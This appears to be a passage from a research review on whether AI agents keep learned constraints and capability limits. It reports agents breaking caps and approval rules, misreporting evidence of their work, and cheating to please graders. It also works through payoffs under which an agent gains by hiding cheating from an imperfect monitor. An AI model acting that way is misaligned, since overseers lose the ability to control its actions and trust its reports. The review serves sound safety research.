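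*CALOS* (Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well simulated quadrotors followed a path after their safety layer was switched off. During training, the layer had corrected the motors' turning forces to limit tilt to 60 degrees and damp rotation. With the layer off, the quadrotors had an average sideways error of 0.062 or 0.067 metres on the training path, depending on the version of the layer, compared with 0.157 metres for quadrotors trained without one. They also earned a higher return, 100.9 compared with 93.2. On a circular path not used in training, the errors were 0.043 and 0.041 metres, compared with 0.165.

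Cesareo and colleagues conclude that the policy had internalized the constraint boundaries. But with the layer off, they report only tracking error and return, not how often the quadrotors tilted too far. Tracking was almost the same with the layer on, which could mean that the layer rarely had to intervene by then, or that the quadrotors sometimes tilted past 60 degrees without losing the path. Turning the layer off tested flying skill, and the circular path tested it under changed conditions, but neither result establishes that the policy kept within the tilt limit without the layer.

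### Rules that do not affect the outcome

Some rules concern how an agent completes a task, not whether it succeeds. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) calls these rules outcome-neutral. In its examples, a language-model agent that makes phone calls should not keep calling somebody who doesn't answer, and one that operates a computer should read a file before changing it. A reward for the final result contains no information about these rules.

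Li and Shi's method keeps the reward for success and adds a program that checks every action against the rules. The agent receives a penalty for a forbidden action and a credit for an action that fulfils a requirement. They also add a few demonstrations of compliant behaviour, because a credit cannot reinforce an action the agent never tries.

The method was tested on a benchmark of command-line tasks, where the penalized actions included deleting whole directories or databases. The results are averages over five training runs of a model with 4 billion parameters.

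| | Reward for success only | With penalties on destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Task success | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

Violations fell by 82%, and the agent did not achieve this by doing less, since the difference in success was well within the variation between runs. On simpler administration and customer-service tasks with high success rates, almost no episodes had violations, whereas agents trained only on success broke a rule in nearly every episode. A penalty has no effect on an agent that has stopped learning, so these results show the kind of compliance that the switch-off test measures.

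It is less certain whether the rules were slack. Li and Shi define outcome-neutral rules as ones that do not determine whether the task is solved, but they also write that breaking such rules often raises the apparent success rate. A rule is binding if breaking it raises the best attainable success rate. It is slack if violations only make it easier to reach a success rate that a compliant agent could also reach, although an agent may still learn to break it during training. The command-line results do not show which kind these rules were, because the model solved only about one task in ten under either training method.

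Penalties worked only when combined with a reward. When Li and Shi trained a larger model to prove theorems using only a penalty for faulty steps, its success rate fell to about zero in all three runs. An agent can avoid faulty steps by attempting nothing, and Tomilin and colleagues found the same retreat into inaction in the hard versions of their Doom tasks.

The penalties also had to be precise. In a customer-service task, a fixed rule reduced violations to 0.38 per episode. When a copy of the model judged violations instead, the rate stayed at 0.94, even though the judge caught every real violation. About 6% of the violations it flagged were false alarms, and Li and Shi attribute the failure to these.

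### Good examples and temporary instructions

An agent can learn from compliant examples alone and still break the rule constantly. Ma and colleagues set position limits for a two-armed robot at the lowest and highest values in the training demonstrations, so every demonstration was within the limits. They trained two existing robot models on these demonstrations, without any safeguard, and measured the share of steps on which all 12 arm joints were within their limits.

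| Task | First model (π0.5) | Second model (Fast-WAM) |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a pot | 83.59% | 15.12% |
| Place a shoe | 20.43% | 5.86% |
| Hang up a mug | 64.62% | 39.69% |
| Place an empty cup | 37.04% | 31.27% |
| Mean | 51.42% | 22.99% |

The models were otherwise competent, with average success rates of 75% and 83%. Adding a limit on joint speed lowered the average safety rates to 48% and 20%.

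Small errors can explain much of this. If each of 12 joints is within its limits on 95% of steps, and the errors are independent, all 12 are within their limits on only 0.95¹² ≈ 54% of steps. Many of the limits were exactly zero, probably because the joint rested there in the demonstrations, so the slightest error in one direction counted as a violation. The robots gained nothing obvious by going outside the limits. They had learned to imitate the demonstrations, and training did not distinguish an error that crossed a limit from an equally small one that did not.

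Ma and colleagues did not enforce the limits while training these models, so there was no enforcement to remove, and the experiment is not one of the three tests. It does show that a policy can fail to learn a constraint even when the constraint appears in every example and obeying it does not reduce reward.

An instruction can also enforce a constraint. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to refuse harmful requests while a safety instruction was present. If a model answers a difficult request unsafely every time, there are no safe answers to reinforce, and the instruction makes some appear. Latif and colleagues then tested the model without the instruction, because people who download an open model may not include it.

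The method creates 30 slightly altered copies of the model in each round and moves the model's weights towards the copies that score best, while a separate term keeps the weights close to their starting values. After training on only 30 different requests, a model with 3 billion parameters produced less unsafe output and kept most of its accuracy in mathematics. This is a switch-off test, and the model retained at least part of what it had learned.

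A temporary instruction has a weakness similar to that of a shield. If every training example includes the instruction, training can improve the score by making the model follow the instruction more closely, without changing how it behaves when the instruction is absent. Only a test without the instruction can show whether that behavior has changed.

### Training on after the penalty has gone

None of these studies ran the continued-training test in full. Li and Shi came closest, with a recipe that gradually reduces the penalties and credits once the agent complies reliably, so that the reward for success again becomes the main signal. They write that this is safe, and agents trained with the complete recipe had very few violations. But they do not report separate violation rates from before and after the reduction, or how long training continued without the penalties. Their comparisons of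 training with and without this reduction, on theorem proving and on chains of file operations, measure task success and learning speed, not compliance.

Their training method gives reasons to expect either result. The agent attempts the same task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt succeeds, none is above average, so the policy does not change and the agent therefore keeps complying.

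Suppose seven of eight attempts comply and six of those succeed, while the eighth breaks a rule and succeeds. The average score is 7/8 = 0.875. The attempt that broke the rule scores 0.125 above this average, while the compliant attempts average 6/7 ≈ 0.857, slightly below it. If this pattern recurs, training on success alone will make violations more common. An agent can therefore keep following a rule on tasks it has mastered while learning to break it on harder ones.

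A direct experiment would keep the rule the same and change only the reward for breaking it. One group of two-speed robots could earn 10 for a fast step and 6 for a slow one, and another group 10 for a fast step and 11 for a slow one. Both would train under the same limit of 25 fast steps until they complied, then continue training on reward alone. Fast steps should become more common in the first group and rarer in the second. If the first group still complied after long training with plenty of exploration, that would be evidence that a policy can retain a constraint even when breaking it would earn more reward. A switch-off test cannot provide this evidence, because the policy is frozen and reward cannot change it.

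## The argument that limits on an agent's capability will not stay learned

A capability-limiting restriction is a rule that narrows what an AI agent may do or use, such as a cap on its compute, time, money, tools or permissions. A general argument predicts that an agent trained to respect such a rule will eventually break it:

1. The restriction rules out some plans that would earn more reward than any permitted plan.
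2. Training and selection make behaviour that earns more reward more common.
3. The signal that teaches compliance misses some violations, or stops at some point.
4. Therefore the agent's behaviour moves to the edge of the restriction and then beyond it.

The core of the argument, as stated in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025), is that restrictions on a system's autonomy remove high-performing courses of action, so optimization favors resisting them. Premise 1 amounts to the claim that the restriction is binding. Premises 1 and 2 together are enough to bring behaviour to the limit, since the best policy under a binding limit on average cost uses the whole allowance. For behaviour to exceed the limit, premise 3 is also required.

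### When breaking the rule earns nothing

Suppose a coding agent may use one hour of computing time per task. Its best program within the hour earns a reward of 6, and its best program with more time earns 9. The cap is binding and lowers the agent's reward by 3. If the grader instead gives zero to every program that took longer than an hour, the cap is slack. More time would still produce a better program, but it would earn nothing. For the same reason, the agent in the Doom benchmark learned not to overload itself.

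A grader can void only the violations it detects. If it detects a share q of them, the violating plan has an expected value of 9(1 − q). The table shows how much expected value the agent then loses by obeying the cap on two tasks, one with a good solution within the hour and one with none.

| Violations detected | Value of the violating plan | Cost of the cap if compliance earns 6 | Cost of the cap if compliance earns 0 |
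|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the first task, the agent gains nothing by violating the cap once the grader detects a third of violations. On the second, any chance of escaping detection makes a violation worthwhile.

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, works out these conditions for agents that can also hide their violations. In his model a completed task earns 1, cheating costs k, and concealing it costs a further c. The monitor detects open cheating with probability d_O and concealed cheating with a lower probability d_K. If the developer withholds the reward whenever the monitor detects cheating, the expected payoffs are

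open cheating: 1 − d_O − k

concealed cheating: 1 − d_K − k − c.

Concealed cheating earns more reward than open cheating whenever d_O − d_K is greater than c. On a task that the agent cannot complete honestly, giving up earns a reward of 0, so the penalty removes cheating only if d_K is greater than 1 − c − k. If c and k are both 0.05, the monitor must catch more than 90% of concealed cheating.

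Suppose the monitor catches 90% of open cheating but only 30% of concealed cheating, so that the expected net reward is 0.05 for open cheating and 0.6 for concealed cheating. If effort reduces the reward for honest work by 0.3, honest work yields 0.7 on a task that the agent is sure it can solve, and the agent works honestly. If the task has a probability w of being impossible, honest work yields 0.7(1 − w), which is less than 0.6 once w exceeds about 14%. The rule is therefore slack when the agent is confident it can solve the task and becomes binding as that confidence falls, even though the monitor is the same.

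A fine on top of the lost reward helps only if the monitor flags concealed cheating more often than it flags honest behaviour. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the fine in this example would have to exceed 0.6/(0.30 − 0.05) = 2.4 times the reward. The developer cannot calculate that figure from the monitor's flags alone, because the flags do not show how many violations the monitor missed.

Making violations worthless, whether or not anyone detects them, is more reliable. The coding agent's grader could score only the version of the program saved at the end of the hour, so that later work would add nothing. In Hochberg's model, cheating then yields −k, or −k − c if concealed, and honest work always yields more. The developer can also raise the value of compliance by rewarding agents for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. In the example, that reward would have to exceed 0.6. The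 developer would also have to check some of the reports, because otherwise an agent could collect the reward on tasks it could have solved. These conditions are exact within the model, but Hochberg has not tested them in training language models.

### Do trained agents pursue reward?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) disputes the common assumption that reinforcement learning produces agents that care about reward. Turner argues that reward strengthens the kinds of thinking and acting that led to it. A robot that earns reward for putting trash in a can becomes better at noticing and moving trash. If it later discovers that a button triggers the reward, it has no particular reason to press the button, because training never strengthened an interest in reward.

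Turner also answers the objection that training selects agents for high reward by pointing out that it selects equally for whatever accompanies reward during training. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training equally favors seeking reward, the goal and red objects.

In the comments on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that once an agent understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task. He therefore expected training to select agents that choose actions this way, unless reward and task completion matched perfectly. Steve Byrnes, another researcher, defended a weaker version of Turner's claim, that an agent will not *necessarily* try to maximize reward. An agent may come to care about the task before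 it cares about reward, and a real agent never explores everything that could change this.

Premise 2 can hold however this dispute is settled, because it concerns what agents do, not what they want. A coding agent that cared only about writing good programs would still exceed its cap if extra time made the programs better and the grader did not notice the violation. The higher reward would then make such violations more common.

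Turner's remarks on exploration are a more serious problem for the premise. He objects that the theorems guaranteeing that reinforcement learning finds a reward-maximizing policy rely on conditions that do not hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. Like the robot that never takes a fast step, an agent that never exceeds its cap during training cannot learn that doing so earns more reward. The premise is therefore most likely to hold for violations that the agent tries, or that resemble behaviour it has already learned.

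Selection can favour rewarded behaviour even if individual agents learn nothing. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models many copies of an agent that choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. Only the copies that chose the rewarded action reproduce. If the environment rewards only task completion, the population that always chooses the task grows fastest. The designers' goals for the agents make no difference, because selection acts only on behaviour. But if the environment rewards following the rule in one generation out of five, a population that always chooses the task dies out after five generations on average. So selection undermines a rule only where the environment doesn't reward following it.

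Turner wrote that he had not yet analysed language models, which learn from a large body of text before reinforcement learning begins. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task.

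| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Across 14 coding tests, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied between tests. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it expects to be rewarded, as Christiano predicted. It does not establish that the model values reward for its own sake, since Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it pursues the grader's approval as a means to something else. For a capability limit, this responsiveness matters more than the reason for it, because an agent like the late version could abandon the limit without further training as soon as it came to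 believe that graders no longer rewarded compliance.

### When the compliance signal stops

Brennan and colleagues also model an agent that learns a rule from experience and then enters an environment that rewards only the task. The agent chooses the task over the rule with probability

(α + k)/(α + β + n),

where n is the number of times it has met the situation, k is the number of those times on which the environment rewarded the task, and α and β describe its initial inclination.

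Suppose α and β are both 1, and on 100 occasions the environment has rewarded only compliance. The agent then breaks the rule with probability 1/102, or about 1%. After ten further occasions on which the environment rewards only the task, the probability is 11/112, or about 10%. After 100, it is one half. An agent that had learned the rule on 1,000 occasions would reach only 1.1% after the first ten, and would need 1,000 to reach one half. The number of occasions needed to reach one half therefore grows in proportion to the length of the original training, but violations can become ten times as common well before that point.

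Forgetting removes much of this protection. If the agent remembered only its last 50 occasions, 25 that rewarded the task would bring it to one half, no matter how long it had followed the rule before. This learner only counts rewards, but Brennan and colleagues found that memory also mattered in small neural networks. They do not claim that deployed language models work the same way.

Premise 3 is false if enforcement never stops and never misses a violation, as with the software block on the insulin agent's doses. Brennan and colleagues model such a prohibition as the limit of an ever stronger initial inclination, so no later experience can overturn it. A prohibition of this kind suits rules where a single violation could end a deployment, but it also prevents experience from correcting a mistaken rule.

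If a permanent filter works, it does not matter whether the agent behind it ever learns the rule. But the agent must not be able to remove the filter. If it can change its own permissions, removing the filter is another plan with its own reward and chance of detection, so the payoff table applies to that plan too.

### How a free rule becomes costly

Suppose a rule forbids an agent from using other machines on its network. At first the agent coordinates them badly, so its best plan that uses them would earn a reward of 5, while its best plan on a single machine earns 6. The rule therefore doesn't reduce the reward it can earn. A more capable version of the agent coordinates the machines well and could earn 9 with them. If its best plan on a single machine still earns 6, the rule now reduces the reward it can earn by 3.

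Giving an agent more plans to choose from cannot lower the best score it can attain. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses this fact to compare ways of optimizing language models against an imperfect score. The largest possible gap between the score and the true quality of the work also cannot shrink as plans are added, but Wahi points out that a particular search may never find the plan with the largest gap. A more capable agent could therefore have a violation available that would raise its score long before training finds it.

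Permitted plans improve with capability too, so the cost of a rule can also fall:

| Agent | Best permitted plan | Best forbidden plan | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Better at coordinating machines | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Also better at using one machine | 10 | 9 | 0 |

If a rule does not reduce the reward an agent can earn, greater capability changes that only when the best forbidden plan comes to earn more than the best permitted one. This is likely when the rule bans a resource that a skilled agent can exploit and a clumsy one cannot. A cap on computing time, however, may reduce reward less if the agent learns to write faster programs. In either case, the original agent's compliance is little evidence about how an agent would behave if the rule reduced the reward it could earn by 3.

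A fixed penalty can also become too small. A penalty of 2 for using other machines leaves the second agent with 9 − 2 = 7, which is more than 6. Brennan and colleagues prove a related result for an agent that weighs the stakes of the task, u_T, against the stakes of the rule, u_C, with fixed weights. If both weights are 1, it breaks the rule with probability

1/(1 + e^(u_C − u_T)).

With u_C = 5, the agent chooses the task 5% of the time when the task stakes are 2, 50% when they are 5 and 95% when they are 8. They conclude that such an agent can be led to choose the task in any situation, including those where humans would never approve, if the task is valuable enough. Giving the task stakes no weight prevents this, but then the agent chooses the task at most half the time, even where humans nearly always want it done. The agent that learns by counting avoids the problem because it responds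 to how often an action earned reward, not to how much the task is worth, though training on the task alone can still change its behaviour.

### What limiting capability can achieve

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, defend limits on capability as a protection against badly specified rewards. They consider an agent that evaluates only outcomes and maximizes a proxy for what its designer wants. If the agent is capable enough, they argue, it will tend to find an outcome that scores well on the proxy but is disastrous for the designer. An agent acting at random would lack the competence to do so much harm.

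Their first theorem gives the minimum information that the proxy must contain about the designer's preferences if the agent's performance is to stay above a safety threshold V:

information ≥ D(V, v)/p.

Here v is slightly above the value the designer gets when the agent optimizes an arbitrary goal, and p is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that the agent can bring about the most attainable outcome. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how different two probabilities are. With V = 0.5 and v = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes.

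That is less than many photographs take up, so the theorem alone does not show that a safe proxy is impractical. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if v or p is far smaller. In an informal estimate that is not part of the proof, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of them in case some proved unattainable.

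The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the proxy in advance, that the agent knows its environment and maximizes the proxy perfectly, and that the values of different outcomes are independent. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes with the same value, but the values of different groups must still be independent. Human preferences have much more structure than that, and a designer who can correct the proxy along the way is in a better position than the theorem assumes.

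Another theorem, called "Goldilocks' Law", concerns an agent that only partially optimizes the proxy. The agent starts from a default mixture of policies and shifts towards those with high proxy scores, and a pressure λ determines how far it shifts. For example, suppose the default chooses at random among 1,000 policies. Of these, 900 achieve nothing and have a proxy score of 0, and 99 are useful, with a true value of 1 and a proxy score of 5. The last policy exploits a loophole and has a true value of −1 and a proxy score of 10. The agent chooses each policy with a probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy score).

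| Pressure λ | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 1 | −0.19 |
| 2 | −0.99 |

Pressure favors the useful policies when it is moderate and the loophole when it is strong. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the default policies sometimes differ in true value, some proxy, at some level of pressure, does better than the default, however little information the designer can provide. The proof does not show how to find that level.

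Capability here means how hard the agent optimizes the proxy, not what tools or permissions it has. The designer sets this optimization pressure from outside, so the theorem shows what a limit can achieve while it holds, but not whether an agent would continue to respect it. Marklund and colleagues leave open the question of when a system that stops learning before deployment is safe.

Maier and colleagues address the question of resistance with an argument, not a theorem. They start from two sources of error: developers cannot write down exactly what they want, and training satisfies the written objective only approximately. They draw on other researchers' results about Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If extreme errors in the measure are more common than extreme true successes, strong optimization selects mainly for errors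 and can make the true result worse. The proofs cover particular families of probability distributions. Nobody can check which case applies to a general-purpose AI system, and Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default.

Their conclusion about resistance also depends on instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different goals will find the same intermediate aims useful, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. They acknowledge that some philosophers dispute this. They also assume that restrictions remove high-performing plans, so their argument gives no reason to expect resistance to a slack restriction. Training that only approximately satisfies its objective may also fail to produce the resistance that the objective would favor.

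The two papers are compatible, and both recommend limits that do not rely on the agent's cooperation. Marklund and colleagues mention keeping a model close to its pretrained version and stopping training early. Maier and colleagues also suggest stopping early, or using a model so small that further optimization cannot take it past a certain point. The developer applies these limits to the training process, so the agent has no rule to learn or unlearn.

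## What tests on language-model agents show

Language-model agents usually receive their restrictions as text. An agent might have instructions to send at most 20 requests to a paid service, or to get approval before it publishes anything, even though its tools would let it do otherwise. The general argument that agents will unlearn such limits assumes that breaking them earns more reward. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks in which this is true and measured how training changed an agent's behaviour.

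### A request cap that costs reward

In each of Shen's tasks, an agent can reach the basic goal while obeying the rules, but some way of breaking them earns more reward than any way of obeying them, which makes the rules binding. Shen confirmed both conditions by running a compliant solution and a violating solution through the tools the agent uses. The violating solution had to score higher than an upper bound on what any compliant solution could earn.

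In the main tasks, the agent completes computing jobs either locally or by sending requests to an outside service. The instructions cap the number of requests, but the tools accept more, and the extra requests produce real additional work. The reward measures this work accurately but does not account for the cap. Real systems also often leave forbidden actions available. Shen cites an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which agents looking for solutions to their tasks got out of an isolated network and reached other organizations' systems.

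The experiments used Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Shen trained one copy on the task reward alone and another on the same reward minus 1 point for any attempt that broke a rule at any stage. The penalty is the same for one excess request as for twenty, so it turns everything beyond the cap into a forbidden region. An agent that has already exceeded the cap therefore has no further reason to limit its requests.

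In one related task, the best compliant solution earned 0.87 and a violating solution earned 0.91, so a penalty of 1 far outweighed the 0.04 gain from that violation.

The table shows results on 24 sets of jobs that the model had not trained on. The model attempted each set twice under a tight cap and twice under a wide one. Work is measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward with penalty |
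|---|---|---|---|
| Tight cap: finished without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Tight cap: earned more than compliance could | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Tight cap: average work | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Wide cap: average work | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

All three versions reached the minimum goal in every attempt under the tight cap and differed only in how much work they did and whether they broke the rule. Training on the task reward alone raised violations from 27.1% to 75.0%. It also made the agent better at its job, since work rose to almost the maximum under the wide cap, which allowed heavy use of the service. A developer who checked only the amount and quality of the work would have seen improvement everywhere.

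With the penalty, the agent broke the cap in 4 of 48 attempts, and it never earned more in those 4 than it could have by complying. Under the tight cap, it did much less work than the agent without the penalty, as expected of an agent that obeys a binding limit.

The agent trained with the penalty had learned to adjust its requests to the cap. The two versions of each task had the same jobs, deadline and scoring but different caps. Under the higher cap, the agent exceeded the lower cap while staying within the higher one in 45 of 48 attempts. On one set of jobs, it sent 9 requests under the lower cap and 17 under the higher one, and its work rose from 0.708 to 1. An agent that had only learned to send few requests would have stayed near 9.

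The agent trained with the penalty also kept to the rule when it was worded differently. On 24 new tasks with three different restricted allowances, each worded in two ways, it profited from a violation in 1 of 288 attempts, compared with 10 for the untrained model and 135 for the model trained only on the task reward. Shen then replaced the overall cap with separate limits for each account, a kind of rule absent from the training. The agent trained with the penalty broke these limits in 15 of 96 attempts, compared with 33 for the untrained model and 78 for the model trained only on the task reward.

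These are switch-off and changed-conditions tests, because the penalty acted only during training. They show that a small language model can learn a binding cap and keep to it in most attempts, even when the numbers and wording change. Li and Shi's penalties on destructive commands had a similar effect, but it was unknown how much following those rules reduced the reward. Shen did not then train the compliant agent on the task reward alone, so the results do not show how long it would keep complying under the pressure that the general argument describes.

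### How quickly task reward undoes compliance

The model's behaviour before training was a poor predictor of its behaviour afterwards. On nine sets of jobs, the untrained model never broke the cap in 36 attempts, but after training on the task reward alone it did so in 32 of 36.

Agents also learned to profit from violations when only some training tasks had a tight cap. Shen found that, after the same amount of training, 81.3% of attempts profited from a violation when all tasks had a tight cap, compared with 18.8% when only a quarter did. When training on the mixture continued for 128 updates, the figure reached 97.9%. The other tasks in the mixture also rewarded heavy but permitted use of the service, which may have strengthened the habit.

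Adding the penalty afterwards helped much less than having it from the start. Shen continued training a model that had already trained on the task reward alone. It broke the cap in 44 of 48 attempts after further training on the task reward alone, and in 34 of 48 after further training with the penalty. That is far more than the 4 in 48 for the model trained with the penalty from the start, though the comparison is rough because the amounts of training and the test tasks differed.

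The training method may explain part of it. Like Li and Shi's, the method scores each attempt against its group's average, so the penalty has no effect when every attempt in a group exceeds the cap. If a model exceeds the cap in 92% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, all the attempts in a group of eight will exceed it about half the time (0.92⁸ ≈ 0.51). For a model that exceeds it in 27% of attempts, this almost never happens.

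### Rules about honest reporting

In another family of tasks, the agent repairs software and publishes evidence that it works. The task reward depends on the published evidence, so an agent can earn more by misreporting than by repairing the software. After training on the task reward alone, the agent broke the rules in all 48 attempts and completed 7.2% of the repair work. With the penalty, it broke no rules in 48 attempts and completed 80.8% of the work.

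The request cap and the reporting rule both lower the reward an agent can earn. Agents that broke the cap did more real work, while agents that broke the reporting rule did so instead of doing real work. A developer who enforces the reporting rule therefore loses only inflated scores, but one who enforces the cap loses output that somebody might want and so has a lasting temptation to loosen it.

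Some of what the agents learned carried over to rules outside their training. Shen took agents trained on resource caps and tested them in a workflow where the owner changes the approval requirements partway through, which voids earlier approvals. All the agents completed all the work. The untrained model finished without a violation in 67.2% of 64 attempts, the model trained only on the task reward in 53.1%, and the model trained with the penalty in 89.1%.

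Most violations in this workflow did not earn the agent more reward than it could have earned by complying. The agent trained only on the task reward committed a violation in 30 attempts and earned more than a compliant agent could have in only 6 of them. The usual failure was closer to carelessness, such as publishing based on an outdated approval.

The transfer had limits. In a harder version that also changed the agent's permission to use an outside vendor, the rates were 42.2%, 45.3% and 56.3%. Training on honest reporting also did little to improve compliance with a resource cap. On new tasks with a cap, agents profited from violations in 27.4% of attempts after training with the penalty and in 32.3% before any training. Training on the task reward alone raised the figure to 45.2%, so most of the penalty's apparent benefit came from avoiding this increase.

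### Matched limits on safety and money

An agent may treat two limits differently even when they have the same form and forbid the same action. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that operate a computer through its screen. In a typical task, the user asks the agent to handle a colleague's email requesting a spa booking for a guest. According to one page, the guest is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. According to another, the booked session is in a hot tub at 40 °C. Neither page points out the conflict, so the agent has to combine them to find it.

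Zhou and colleagues took 47 rules with a numerical safety limit and replaced each limit with one on budget, capacity, deposit or deadline. For example, a doctor's advice to a guest with lung disease to stay below 2,500 m became a ban on tours above £250. To keep the comparison matched, they left the website, the people and the steps of the task the same. They ran both versions on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with and without its extended reasoning. The table shows how often the agent made the forbidden booking.

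| Where the limit appeared | Safety limit | Budget or similar limit |
|---|---|---|
| On screen only, without reasoning | 82.3% | 100% |
| On screen only, with reasoning | 52.6% | 92.6% |
| In the user's instruction, without reasoning | 7.8% | 61.0% |
| In the user's instruction, with reasoning | 1.5% | 38.5% |

The agent broke the budget-type limits more often in every comparison. Zhou and colleagues had planned in advance to test a narrower question, whether moving the limit into the user's instruction helps more for safety limits. Without reasoning, the move helped more for safety limits by 35.5 percentage points. With reasoning, the estimated difference was −3.0 points (95% interval −20.7 to 15.6), which is inconclusive.

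The agent may also not have regarded the two kinds of limit as equally firm. When it broke a budget limit that the user had stated, it named the limit in its final message more than 60% of the time. In one run, it booked a £120 climbing session for a child with £105 of credit and reported a £15 shortfall to sort out. It had noticed that the price exceeded the credit and decided that the limit was negotiable. Many people might have done the same, but two annotators who reviewed a sample of the safety tasks would not have made any of the harmful bookings as requested.

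Every limit in the comparison capped a quantity or set a deadline, and complying always meant not confirming the booking as requested. The agent received no reward or penalty during the test, so the difference must come from what the model had learned before. Most likely, its earlier training dealt with harm to people far more than with other people's budgets. If so, agents may also treat caps on compute, time or spending as less binding than safety rules. However, the test covered only one model, and its budgets limited what a customer could buy rather than what the agent could use.

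### Pressure and missing information

An agent may break a rule because a task seems urgent, or because the rule is no longer in its context. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) varied these two causes separately. Its agents did office and technical work in simulated settings, such as sorting a mailbox or recovering a failed service, and they could always finish by permitted means. In half the runs, the instructions added urgency, such as an approaching deadline. In half the runs, the software replaced the agent's history with a summary that kept its progress but left out what it was not allowed to do. The study also made a forbidden action available partway through half the runs.

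The first experiment covered five models and six kinds of work in 1,200 runs. No agent broke a rule when the forbidden action was unavailable. The table shows the share of runs with a violation when that action was available. The figures for runs with the rules in view are derived from the published totals.

| | No added urgency | Added urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in view | 8.7% | 10.0% |
| Rules left out of the summary | 49.3% | 60.7% |

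Losing the rules raised the violation rate far more than urgency did. Urgency raised the rate by only 3.2 percentage points over all runs, but no violation was possible in half of them. Where the rules were missing and the forbidden action was available, urgency raised it by 11.4 points. The effect varied between models, from a rise of 26.6 points to a fall of 6.7.

Ying and colleagues then tested ten new kinds of work, in which the task was always urgent and a forbidden action was always available. Without the rules, 62% of 250 runs ended in a violation. When they restored the full statement of what the agent was authorized to do and changed nothing else, none of 250 runs did. In four of the ten settings, chosen because violations had been common there, they also tested a summary of the history that kept the rules. The violation rate was 0% with that summary and 87% with the one that left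 the rules out.

In one of these settings, the agent was supposed to prepare the rollback of a faulty software release and wait for the release owner's approval. The summary included the goal and the version to return to, but not the need for approval. All 25 agents carried out the rollback without waiting.

The agents had no way of knowing about the approval requirement, so this was not a failure to keep a learned rule. The experiment does show that these models had no strong habit of asking before they took consequential steps. Their good behaviour depended on the text they were given, and even then 9.33% of the runs in the first experiment ended in a violation with the rules in view and a forbidden action available.

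Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* that rules can weaken in a similar way whenever agents pass work to each other. An order not to delete anything outside one folder can become a request to clean up irrelevant files, and permission to read a file can become permission to edit it. They propose storing each rule as data, with a version number and a defined scope, and having software check it before every critical action. This works only for rules that a program can test.

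An agent can also fail to apply a rule that it can see. In Zhou and colleagues' main tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash without reasoning made the harmful booking in 58.3% of runs when the colleague's email spelled out the danger, and in 14.4% when the user's instruction quoted the same sentence. Reasoning did not fully solve the problem. One later version of the model made the harmful booking in about 15% of runs when the danger was not spelled out, and it had written down the conflict before confirming more than four fifths of those bookings.

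In the same tests, the proprietary models from Anthropic and OpenAI made harmful bookings in at most 3.6% of runs. They also completed only 24.2% to 83.6% of the harmless versions of the tasks, while the general-purpose open and lower-cost models completed at least 91.8%, so the proprietary models' safety came partly from completing fewer tasks.

### When the rules make the task impossible

The agents in Ying and colleagues' tests could always finish their work by permitted means, so urgency gave them little reason to break a rule. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, instead chose requests that conflicted with the rules. They added strict rules to existing tests of travel planning, web browsing and tool use, and to a medical scenario. In one example, a traveller had to reach Tokyo by nine in the morning, the rules forbade flying, and the fastest train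 arrived five hours late. The agent should have explained that the request was impossible, but after trying every train it booked a flight as an exception.

The table shows the average share of applicable rules that the agents followed and the share of tasks in which they reached the goal. Reaching the goal counted as a success even if the agent broke rules on the way. A justified refusal of an impossible request also counted as a success.

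| Model | Rules followed, low → high pressure | Goals reached, low → high pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% → 54.5% | 60.9% → 69.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% → 39.7% | 48.1% → 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% → 46.8% | 66.3% → 58.5% |
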